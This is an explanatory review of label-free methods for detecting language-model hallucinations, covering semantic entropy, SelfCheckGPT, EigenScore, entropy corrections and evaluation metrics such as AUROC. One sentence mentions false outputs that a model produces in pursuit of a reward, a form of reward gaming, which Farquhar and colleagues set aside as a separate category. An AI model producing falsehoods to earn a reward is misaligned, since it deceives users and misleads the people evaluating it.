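# Detecting language-model hallucinations without labelled examples, and how well the methods work on new kinds of data

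## What is being detected, and how detectors are judged

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models write false statements as fluently as true ones, and the false ones are commonly called hallucinations. Known cases include invented legal precedents and false claims in news articles. Hallucination detection means flagging these outputs automatically. A detector usually gives each answer a risk score, and the system using it can then withhold the answer, warn the user or look up the facts.

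Detectors are broadly either supervised or label-free. A supervised detector learns from answers that people, or an automatic check against an answer key, have marked right or wrong. A label-free detector, which most papers call unsupervised, uses other signals, such as disagreement between repeated answers to the same question. Advocates of label-free detectors argue that they hold up better when the questions, the subject or the model changes, because they never learned the quirks of one set of examples. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what counts as a hallucination, a label and a change.

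### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

People use the word hallucination for two different faults. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, separates factuality, which is agreement with facts about the world, from faithfulness, which is support from a document the model was supposed to rely on. An output can have either fault without the other. For example, a summary of a medical report can add a true fact that the report does not contain, or faithfully repeat the report's mistake. To cover both faults, a hallucination can be defined as a fluent output that is false or not supported by the source it should rely on.

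The same dataset can test either reading comprehension or recall. SQuAD is a set of reading-comprehension questions that come with Wikipedia passages containing the answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, removed the passages because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. The models then had to answer from recall, so a detector's score on SQuAD means little unless the reader knows whether the passages were included.

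The same paper, published in *Nature*, separates confabulations from other hallucinations, which is the distinction that matters most for label-free detection. A confabulation is both wrong and arbitrary, so the answer changes when someone asks the same question again. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib with identical instructions, a model sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12 "C", and sometimes the confabulation KRAS G12 "D".

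Suppose instead that the model had picked up the "D" from a mistaken source and gave it every time. The harm to a reader would be the same, but asking again would not reveal the error. A wrong answer that the model repeats consistently or gives with high probability is called a confident error. Farquhar and colleagues set such errors aside, along with systematic failures of reasoning and false outputs that a model produces in pursuit of a reward. They consider it unhelpful to group all of these as hallucination, since the causes differ even where the symptoms look alike. The categories can still overlap. An arithmetic slip that appears in three samples out of ten is both a reasoning failure and a confabulation, because the first term names a cause and the second a pattern of behaviour.

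Researchers test for confabulations using datasets whose answer keys show whether an answer is wrong, but not whether it is arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues therefore measured how well their method predicts wrong answers of every kind, including kinds it was never meant to find, and described the result as a lower bound on its ability to find confabulations. That description is fair, but users mostly want to avoid wrong answers whatever their cause, and for that purpose the score depends on the mix of errors in the dataset. A detector based on disagreement will score well if most mistakes are confabulations and poorly if most are common misconceptions.

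### How often current models guess

Better models have not made the problem go away. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, run by a firm that tests AI models independently of their makers. Its "hallucination rate" takes all the questions that a model did not get right and counts the share on which it gave a wrong answer:

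incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Its late October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

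A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it answers about 12 questions in every 100 wrongly. That is more than half of the 21 it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort, gets only 58% right, but it gives wrong answers to just 11% of the remaining questions, or about 5 in every 100 overall. A low rate of wrong answers on these remaining questions doesn't show that a model knows much, either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, at 8%.

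Hallucination rates have fallen over the past year, at least at OpenAI. When the benchmark appeared, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, and revised ambiguous ones, so older and newer rates are not strictly comparable. The change seems to have mattered little for GPT-6 Astra, whose rate on the new set was 50%. None of these rates separates confabulations from confident errors, because a wrong answer counts the same whether or not the model would repeat it.

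### Where a detector gets its signal

Language models process text in tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different answers even if only the random seed changes.

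A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choices are. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "C" a probability of 0.8 and "D" a probability of 0.2 for the last letter of the Sotorasib answer. At temperature 1, it writes "D" one time in five. At 0.5, the odds in favour of "C" rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and "D" appears about 6% of the time. At 0.1, the odds are about a million to one.

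Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at temperature 1 to measure disagreement, then drew one more at 0.1 to represent the model's best answer and graded that one. In the invented case above, the ten samples would disagree but the graded answer would be correct. The detector would flag the answer, with some justification, but the flag would count as a mistake in the scoring.

Other detectors use the model's internal computations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers before producing probabilities, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. It often uses logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. An accuracy probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong. Probes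 need access to the model's internals, which a company selling a model over the internet may not provide. At the time of the *Nature* experiments, neither hidden states nor token probabilities were available for GPT-4, so the researchers had to use only its written answers.

### How many labels "unsupervised" allows

The clearest label-free methods use no answers marked right or wrong. The best known is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. It needs a second model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 partly because it led to good detection results, and measuring those results requires marked answers. Labels therefore influenced one design decision, but that is much less than fitting a classifier to each dataset, so calling the method label-free seems fair.

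A few labelled examples can also go into the prompt. In the P(True) method, the model receives several of its own sampled answers, then its main answer, and then a question about whether the main answer is true. The score is the probability the model gives to "True". Farquhar and colleagues put up to 20 solved examples before the question and classed the method as supervised "in-context". Without these examples, P(True) needs no labels, so results reported under that name may come from either a supervised detector or a label-free one.

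Papers commonly call a detection method unsupervised even when labelled answers were used to tune it. Any risk score needs a threshold before it can trigger a refusal, and the obvious way to choose one is with labelled answers. This does little harm, because the usual measure of detector quality does not involve a threshold. A method that reads hidden states also needs a layer to read, and a researcher may try every layer on a small labelled set and keep the best. This is more serious, because the choice of layer changes the scores themselves, and the layer that works best on trivia may not be the best one for arithmetic. Strictly, a detector whose layer was chosen with labelled answers is lightly supervised.

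The clearest case of a supervised detector is one trained on labelled examples. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, trained a logistic regression as a comparison for semantic entropy. It predicted from the model's final hidden state whether the model's answer was correct, and was trained on 400 questions from each dataset. The same classifier, trained the same way, counts as label-free if it learns from pseudo-labels, which are produced automatically from a source such as the model's own uncertainty.

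### When the data changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the data someone built or tuned a detector on and the data it meets in use. Several quite different things can shift:

- The questions or their domain, as when a detector trained on trivia has to deal with life-science questions.
- The base rate, which is the share of answers that are wrong. On the AA-Omniscience figures above, and leaving partial answers aside, this is about 13% of attempted answers for Claude Fable 5.2 and 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon.
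- The answer format. The single-sentence answers in the *Nature* experiments averaged 96 characters. The biographies that GPT-4 wrote for the same paper averaged 442 and made several claims each, some true and some false.
- The mix of error types, for instance from gaps in knowledge, where answers vary, to popular myths, where they don't.
- The model. Hidden states in two models can differ in length, and even where the lengths match, the hundredth number in one has no particular relation to the hundredth in the other. An accuracy probe generally has to be trained afresh.

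Changes in subject, error rate and mix of errors tend to occur together. Moving from trivia to biomedical questions, for example, changes the subject and most likely the other two as well, so a drop in a detector's performance is not enough to identify which change caused it.

In-distribution testing trains the detector on some questions from a dataset and tests it on others from the same dataset, which keeps conditions as steady as possible. Out-of-distribution testing trains it on one source and tests it on another. Farquhar and colleagues used five datasets, and for each they averaged the results of classifiers each trained on a single one of the other four. Leave-one-dataset-out testing is easier. It trains the detector on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Varied training data gives a supervised detector a better chance of learning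 something general, so one that fails after training on a single dataset may do respectably here. If all the datasets consist of short factual questions, however, the test covers new questions but provides little evidence about new formats. A strictly label-free detector has no training set, so its results are the same under all three designs.

### Scoring a detector

The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

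If a detector gives two wrong answers risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would not change it. It also doesn't depend on the base rate of wrong answers. With ten copies of each right answer, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but any fixed threshold that flags right answers would flag ten times as many of them for the same number of wrong ones.

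Rejection accuracy is closer to what a user would notice. The system answers only the questions with the lowest risk scores, declines the rest, and the measure is its accuracy on those it answered. The same five answers give:

| Share answered | Riskiest answer kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 (right) | 100% |
| 40% | 0.3 (right) | 100% |
| 60% | 0.4 (wrong) | 67% |
| 80% | 0.5 (right) | 75% |
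| 100% | 0.9 (wrong) | 60% |

The area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC) summarises accuracy at all the cut-offs in one number. Here it is about 0.80, the average of the five accuracies. A perfect ordering would reach 0.87, because two of the five answers are wrong, and a random ordering would average 0.60. With a model that is right nine times in ten, a random ordering would average 0.90. AURAC can rank detectors that score the same answers from the same model, but a higher value on another dataset may only mean that the questions were easier.

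AUROC scores are somewhat easier to compare across benchmarks, but still not fully comparable. Belikova and Rykov treat a detector's score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together. In an extreme example from benchmarks that mark exactly where an error lies in the text, the same prediction scored anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotation and its metric used characters, words, named entities or whole sentences.

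## Sampling several answers and measuring disagreement

Several label-free detectors sample extra answers from the model and turn disagreement among the answers into a risk score. They differ mainly in how they compare the answers.

The best known of these methods is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Farquhar and colleagues revised it for the *Nature* paper.

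### Entropy over meanings

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of possibilities. If P(y|x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to question x, the entropy is

H(x) = −Σ P(y|x) ln P(y|x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the model always gives the same answer, and it rises as the model divides its probability more evenly among more answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

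The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Farquhar and colleagues call the entropy computed from these products "naive" because it counts every difference in wording as a different answer. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The naive entropy is 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

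Semantic entropy applies this correction to a sample of answers. The *Nature* version has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into the same group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then divide by the total so that the group probabilities sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities.

If P(Cᵢ|x) is the probability of group i after step 3, the formula is

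SE(x) ≈ −Σ P(Cᵢ|x) ln P(Cᵢ|x)

Step 3 needs the division because the method corrects for length. Longer answers have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them, which gives both answers a value of 0.9. Two such answers in one group would have a combined "probability" of 1.8, so the totals need rescaling. The researchers say the length correction helped in their preliminary experiments but has little theoretical justification.

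A simpler variant, discrete semantic entropy, ignores the model's probabilities and counts answers. With M sampled answers, it uses

P(Cᵢ|x) ≈ (number of answers in group i) / M

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. The discrete entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and would reach its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differed. The discrete variant works with any model that returns text, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the full version.

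Both variants assign one score to the question rather than a separate score to each answer. In the example above, a user would see 0.90 whether they received the majority answer or the one that differed.

The first published gains from grouping by meaning were modest. Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of openly available models, on trivia questions (the TriviaQA dataset) and on conversational questions about a supplied passage (CoQA). With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, against 0.80 for length-corrected naive entropy. On CoQA the figures were 0.77 and 0.75. The *Nature* experiments found a wider gap. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and naive entropy 0.691. (It also beat a supervised classifier.)

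Several things changed between the two sets of results. In a blog post about the *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues write that bugs in the 2023 code had made the earlier results much worse than they should have been. They had also changed the formula from an equally weighted average of the groups' log-probabilities to one that weights each group by its probability, which worked much better in practice. The models in the later tests also answered in full sentences, which can be reworded in many more ways than a name or a date.

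### Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing

The grouping step relies on entailment. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" on its own doesn't entail anything about France.

Farquhar and colleagues tried two kinds of model to check whether one answer entails another. The first was DeBERTa, a fairly small language model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The second was a general-purpose model given a prompt for the same task, and they chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers. With either model, the algorithm takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. An answer that matches no group starts a new one. For ten answers,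 this takes nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison made in both directions.

Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa's judgments by hand on 300 samples from each dataset and found them correct 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. This accuracy is good, but the remaining errors directly affect the risk score.

One error in the *Nature* paper came from the question "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?" Of the three sampled answers printed, two gave the date as 1 October 1998 and one gave only the year. The algorithm groups answers only if each entails the other, and a year doesn't entail a full date, so it formed two groups. Counting the three answers equally gives an entropy of 0.64 nats, and the detector wrongly flagged a confabulation, while naive entropy did not. The system can also make the opposite error. For a question about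 which part of the body encephalitis inflames, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, which would hide a real disagreement.

Whether the difference between a date and a year matters depends on what the user wants to know. A lawyer checking a filing deadline would want those two answers treated as different. A general-purpose entailment model can't determine this from the two sentences alone, so Farquhar and colleagues advise anyone deploying the method to look at real examples from their own application.

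Imperfect judgments also make the groups depend on the order of the answers. If A matches B and B matches C, then A should match C, but a noisy judge can accept the first two matches and reject the third. Li and Du try to avoid this problem in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026). They score the similarity of every pair of answers, using both an entailment model and sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning), and let each answer belong partly to several groups. They report more stable scores when samples are few or the entailment judgments are noisy. However, their method adds settings that may not suit a new dataset, such as the number of groups and how sharply to separate them. Strict two-way entailment is still in use, for example in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that compares hallucination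 detectors across different kinds of text.

### Splitting long answers into claims

Semantic entropy suits answers that make a single claim. A biography makes many claims, and two sampled biographies could agree on some and differ on others. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because the next sentence might be about the person's family in one sample and their career in another. The samples would then differ in what they mention, even if the model could state all the facts correctly.

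Farquhar and colleagues instead use a language model to split the passage into separate factual claims and, for each claim, write six questions to which it could be the answer. For the claim that someone trained as an architect, one question might be "What was her profession?" The original model answers each question three times, and the algorithm computes discrete semantic entropy over the three new answers plus the original claim. The claim's risk score is the average entropy over the six questions.

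Including the original claim among the answers makes the score depend on what the passage says. If the three new answers agree with the claim, the entropy for that question is 0. If they agree with one another but not with the claim, it is 0.56. If the claim and the three new answers all differ, it is 1.39.

To test the method, the researchers built a dataset called FactualBio. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers checked the 150 claims in these biographies by hand and found that 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than both asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true and a version of P(True) adapted to long text. P(True) did slightly better only when the system rejected the riskiest 20% of claims.

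This is encouraging, but the test was small, covering one model and one kind of text. False claims in the same biography may also share a cause, so the 45 errors amount to fewer than 45 independent tests. The design relied partly on labels, since the researchers chose DeBERTa to judge entailment here because it gave a higher AUROC on training data. They also loosened the matching rule so that entailment in one direction was enough, as long as neither text contradicted the other. They identify question-writing as the main source of the method's errors, since the generated questions sometimes missed an obvious aspect of the claim.

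The method also takes a lot of computation, with 18 new answers for every claim, or 2,700 for the whole dataset. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a study of how hallucinations accumulate in long outputs, uses less computation by reusing the same 25 samples for every claim. It draws the samples from the original prompt and sorts them by whether each one entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a given claim. The score is the entropy over these three groups. Oddly, this means the score is 0 if all 25 samples contradict the claim, just as it is if they all entail it.

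### Checking sentences against other drafts

In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales have the model write a main passage at temperature 0, then 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. They score each sentence in the main passage by how poorly the other passages support it. A sentence that all 20 contradict scores close to 1.

The researchers tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples. Three of them show the range of cost:

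- The cheapest counts words. A word that rarely appears in any of the passages makes the sentence suspect.
- An entailment model estimates the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence, and the score is the average over the 20 samples.
- A language model reads each sample and answers yes or no to whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the score is again the average.

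Manakul and colleagues tested these on 238 biographical passages written by GPT-3, in which human annotators had labelled 1,908 sentences. About 73% of the sentences contained an error. The researchers measured performance with AUC-PR, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged sentences that are wrong) against recall (the share of wrong sentences that the detector flags). Chance on this measure equals the share of sentences in the class the detector is looking for, which was 73% for wrong sentences and 27% for accurate ones.

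The yes-or-no version scored 93.4% at finding wrong sentences and 67.1% at finding accurate ones. The entailment version scored 92.5% and 66.1%. Word counting scored 85.6% and 58.5%, roughly as good as using GPT-3's own token probabilities.

Part of this success came from easy cases. In 32 of the passages, GPT-3 had invented everything. Both detectors did much less well when Manakul and colleagues removed these passages and looked only for seriously wrong sentences. The yes-or-no version scored 53.2% and the entailment version 45.2%, still above the chance level of 29.7%.

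With 20 samples and an average of eight sentences per passage, the yes-or-no version needs about 160 extra model calls to check one passage. Using four samples cuts this to 32 and only slightly lowers the correlation between the detector's passage scores and the human ones, from 0.783 to 0.765. The entailment version needs even less computation, and the researchers suggest that it may be the most practical.

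### Measuring spread in the hidden states

EigenScore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues proposed in *INSIDE* (2024), compares the hidden states of sampled answers instead of their texts. They sample K answers, usually ten, and take the hidden state of each answer's last token at the model's middle layer, because they think it summarises the meaning of the whole answer. Paraphrases should have similar hidden states, so the method doesn't need a separate entailment model.

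If each hidden state has d numbers, the K of them form the columns of a matrix Z with d rows. Chen and colleagues compute a K-by-K covariance matrix:

G = ZᵀJZ, where J = I − (1/d)11ᵀ

I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of d ones. Multiplying by J subtracts from each hidden state the average of its own numbers. Each entry of G then measures how closely two of the answers match. The score is

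EigenScore = (1/K) log det(G + αI) = (1/K) Σ log λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the K eigenvalues of G + αI. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue measures how far the answers extend in one independent direction. The small constant α, set to 0.001, keeps every eigenvalue above zero so that its logarithm exists. If the hidden states followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, this sum of logarithms would measure their entropy, apart from constants, which makes EigenScore a continuous relative of semantic entropy.

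Two of the paper's examples show how the numbers behave. Asked who said "I will not go quietly into the night", the model variously named Douglas MacArthur, Elvis Presley, Robin Williams, Robert F. Kennedy and Dwight Eisenhower. Six of the ten eigenvalues were above the 0.001 floor, and the score was −1.61. This was above the threshold of −1.74, so the detector correctly flagged the answer. (The published scores use base-10 logarithms.)

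When asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, the model answered "the Detroit Red Wings" every time, but the correct answer was the Montreal Canadiens. One eigenvalue was 5.2 and the other nine were at the floor, which gave a score of (0.72 − 27)/10, or −2.63. In another example, the model repeated a correct answer and the score was also −2.63. No measure of disagreement can separate these two cases, because the answers agree in both. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce such repetition by trimming extreme values from the model's hidden states as it generates answers. This raised AUROC by at most 1.8 points, and the method still missed the Stanley Cup error.

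EigenScore did clearly better than the simpler methods on the two reading-comprehension datasets. With LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, its AUROC was 0.80 on CoQA and 0.82 on SQuAD, while a measure of word overlap between the sampled answers reached 0.75 on both. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, EigenScore reached 0.83, slightly less than a much simpler score based on the probabilities of a single answer. Chen and colleagues also report that EigenScore beat semantic entropy on CoQA, 0.71 to 0.65, with the same model. This comparison is weak evidence because they took the semantic entropy figures from another paper instead of running both methods side by side.

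On CoQA, using a layer near the beginning or end of the model gave much worse results than using one near the middle. Confirming that the same holds for a new model would require labelled answers.

### How many samples are enough

Sampling takes up most of the computation in all these methods. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes around ten times as much computation as answering the question. They say about five samples are plenty, although they used ten in their experiments. Kuhn and colleagues saw no significant improvement beyond ten on CoQA. Chen and colleagues found that EigenScore improved up to about 15 samples on a set of real Google queries, and they recommend 20. Once the samples exist, calculating EigenScore adds only about 0.06 seconds per question.

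Ten samples may be enough to rank questions usefully but too few to measure the entropy accurately. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues examined this problem in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). A rare meaning may not turn up in ten draws, so counting only the observed groups makes the model look more consistent than it is. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from limited sightings, and McCabe and colleagues use their solution.

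The key quantity is the number of meanings that appear exactly once. If many do, there are probably others still unseen. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the share of the model's total probability that belongs to meanings already observed, is

coverage = 1 − (meanings seen once) / (number of samples)

In the earlier example of groups of six, three and one, one meaning appeared only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is 0.9. An entropy formula that allows for the estimated 10% probability of unseen meanings gives about 1.06 nats instead of 0.90. McCabe and colleagues combine the Good–Turing estimate with a second one, based on how strongly the answers entail one another, to handle cases such as ten answers that all differ in meaning, where the Good–Turing estimate falls to zero.

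The error is the difference between a ten-sample estimate and semantic entropy computed from 100 samples. It was by far the largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where the uncorrected method was typically off by about 1.3 to 1.4 nats, depending on the model. The correction reduced this to between 0.8 and 0.9 nats. On HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions supplied with supporting text, the typical error was 0.8 nats or less even without the correction.

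If ten samples understate the entropy more for biomedical questions than for general ones, a detector whose threshold was chosen on general questions will miss too many biomedical errors. Some of the extra variety in the BioASQ answers may also be harmless, because a question can have up to 15 reference answers. A model that names a different correct gene each time will have high semantic entropy without making any mistakes.

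A more accurate entropy estimate may not detect hallucinations much better. McCabe and colleagues found that estimating how many different meanings the model could produce, without calculating entropy, identified wrong answers better than all but one of the other methods that use only the model's text. *SENECA* (2026) and *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) propose similar corrections. The first makes entropy estimates more accurate for small samples, and the second reports that its correction improves detection of wrong answers mainly when samples are fewest. These corrections are therefore most useful to people who can draw only a few samples. Training a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer would save more computation, but the detector would then need a training set.

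### Temperature and prompts

A detector with no training set still has settings, and one that works for a particular model or dataset may not work for another.

If the sampling temperature is too low, the answers hardly vary, and if it is too high, even a model that would otherwise answer correctly produces nonsense. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5 on both of their datasets. At 1.5, many answers were meaningless strings of words from the passage, and DeBERTa's accuracy at judging whether two answers matched fell to 61%. Chen and colleagues also found that performance dropped sharply above 1. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their *Nature* experiments and did not find the method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling.

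These findings needn't conflict, because Kuhn and colleagues used models trained only to continue text, whereas the later study used models trained further to follow instructions. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), instruction-trained models may vary their answers very little even when they are uncertain. Raising the temperature can help, but it also makes the samples less reliable. Finding the best temperature for a new model generally requires comparing detection scores on labelled answers.

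The wording of the prompt also affects how much the answers vary. In the biography experiment, GPT-4 tended to give long, heavily hedged answers unless the prompt asked for as few words as possible. It also often declined to answer. Ten refusals would form one group with zero entropy because they all mean the same thing, and the detector would rate the claim as safe. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by setting the entropy to its maximum if more than half the answers contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". That list suited GPT-4 in 2023, but it would miss refusals with other wording, such as "I can't confirm that", and refusals in other languages, such as French.

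### Mathematics and other languages

Checks based on disagreement work well on biographies, because an invented date or job title tends to change from one sample to the next. Mathematical solutions are harder to compare, because two solutions can share nearly every step and end with different answers, or reach the same answer by different methods.

*SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) tested SelfCheckGPT on both kinds of text, using the GPT-3 biographies described above and GPT-4o's solutions to 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each problem. The researchers picked one to grade and used the other four for comparison. Only 137 of the graded solutions (14%) were fully correct. The table gives AUC-PR for finding accurate text and the correlation between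 the detector's scores and the human labels.

| SelfCheckGPT version | AUC-PR, biographies | AUC-PR, AIME | Correlation, biographies | Correlation, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 27% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Word counting | 58% | 15% | 0.65 | not reported |
| Entailment model | 66% | 17% | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Yes-or-no questions to GPT-3.5 | 67% | 57% | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Word counting and the entailment model were nearly useless on the AIME solutions. The entailment model got an AUC-PR of 88% for finding wrong solutions, but a random score would get about 86%, because 86% of the solutions contained an error. The results therefore don't support the claim by Muhammed and colleagues that the methods remained good at detecting wrong solutions and failed only at recognising right ones.

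The yes-or-no version with GPT-3.5 held up much better, and relative to chance its AUC-PR was higher on AIME than on the biographies. But the choice of checker made a large difference. With GPT-4o answering a similar yes-or-no question, the score for finding accurate text fell from 74% on biographies to 24% on AIME. The two tests differed in more than subject, since the AIME test had four comparison texts instead of 20 and judged whole solutions instead of sentences. Even so, we can't assume that an entailment model that does well on biographies will work on competition mathematics.

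Results across languages are more favourable. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), tested four open models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models made many more mistakes in the languages with less training text. For example, Llama-70B knew the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German but gave wrong answers in the other three languages. The detectors included semantic entropy and the word-counting form of SelfCheckGPT. Their performance fell much less than the models' accuracy, often several times less.

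That contrast is partly so large because of the measures used. A model's accuracy can fall to zero, while a detector's AUROC is unlikely to fall far below 0.5. The detectors sometimes did better in another language than in English, which is a better reason for optimism. The sampling methods still did worse than a classifier trained on the model's internal activations with labelled answers in the same language.

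The researchers also had to adapt semantic entropy. They replaced the entailment model with sentence embeddings from LaBSE, a multilingual model, and grouped two answers together if their similarity exceeded 0.75, a cut-off they chose after native speakers examined the groupings. They also wrote separate prompts for each language because the models often replied in English to questions in other languages. These changes didn't require anyone to mark answers right or wrong, but someone who could read Hindi, Bengali and Urdu had to check the results.

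## Scoring a single answer from its probabilities or the model's own verdict

Drawing ten answers to check one takes a lot of computation. Detectors that need less work mainly from the answer the user sees. Some use the probabilities the model computed while writing it, and others ask the model to judge the answer.

### Average token probability

A common score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. For a question x and an answer made up of N tokens, it is

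score = (1/N) Σ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

where sᵢ is the i-th token. The lower the average, the riskier the answer. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is exp(−score) and ranks answers in the same order of risk. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. At 2, the tokens were on average as uncertain as a coin toss.

As in semantic entropy, averaging corrects for length, which matters most when length is correlated with difficulty. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses averaging because harder programming problems tend to need longer programs.

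Averaging has its own bias. Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, a year, and gives it a probability of 0.3. If the same year appears in a sentence with nineteen routine tokens at 0.99 each, the average probability per token rises to 0.93, although the model is no surer of the year. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found biases in both directions when they tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on translation, summarisation and school mathematics. Longer outputs looked less certain when measured by total probability and more certain when measured by perplexity.

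They correct the score by fitting a straight line that predicts it from the output's length, then keeping only the part the line doesn't explain. This needs no labels for translation, where length had little to do with quality. But longer solutions to the mathematics problems were more often wrong, while longer summaries were slightly better. For those tasks, they used graded outputs to restore the useful part of the length effect, which makes the correction supervised. The correction for one of these tasks also can't simply be reused for the other, because length is related to quality in opposite directions.

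Wording distorts this score, as it does naive entropy. If a model gives "It's" a probability of 0.4 and then "Paris" 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.6, whereas the one-word answer "Paris" could score 0.9 despite meaning the same thing. Grouping paraphrases can't correct this when there is only one answer.

Average log-probability is still better than guessing. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama models on seven benchmarks ranging from trivia to code. Perplexity, which is calculated from average log-probability, had average AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.65, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for semantic entropy. Some older results for probability scores may be too high, because the automatic grading also depended on answer length. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found that answer length alone looked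 competitive as a detector when word overlap decided which answers were correct, but came last when a language model did the grading.

A cut-off on this score remains valid only if the answers stay similar in length, phrasing and proportion of routine words. Moving from one-word trivia answers to full sentences changes all three, even if the questions are the same.

### Asking whether the answer is true

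P(True) avoids much of the wording problem by measuring the probability of the model's verdict on an answer rather than the probability of the answer itself. In the basic version, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed a model only the question and one proposed answer, with the options (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability that the next token is option A, however the answer is worded.

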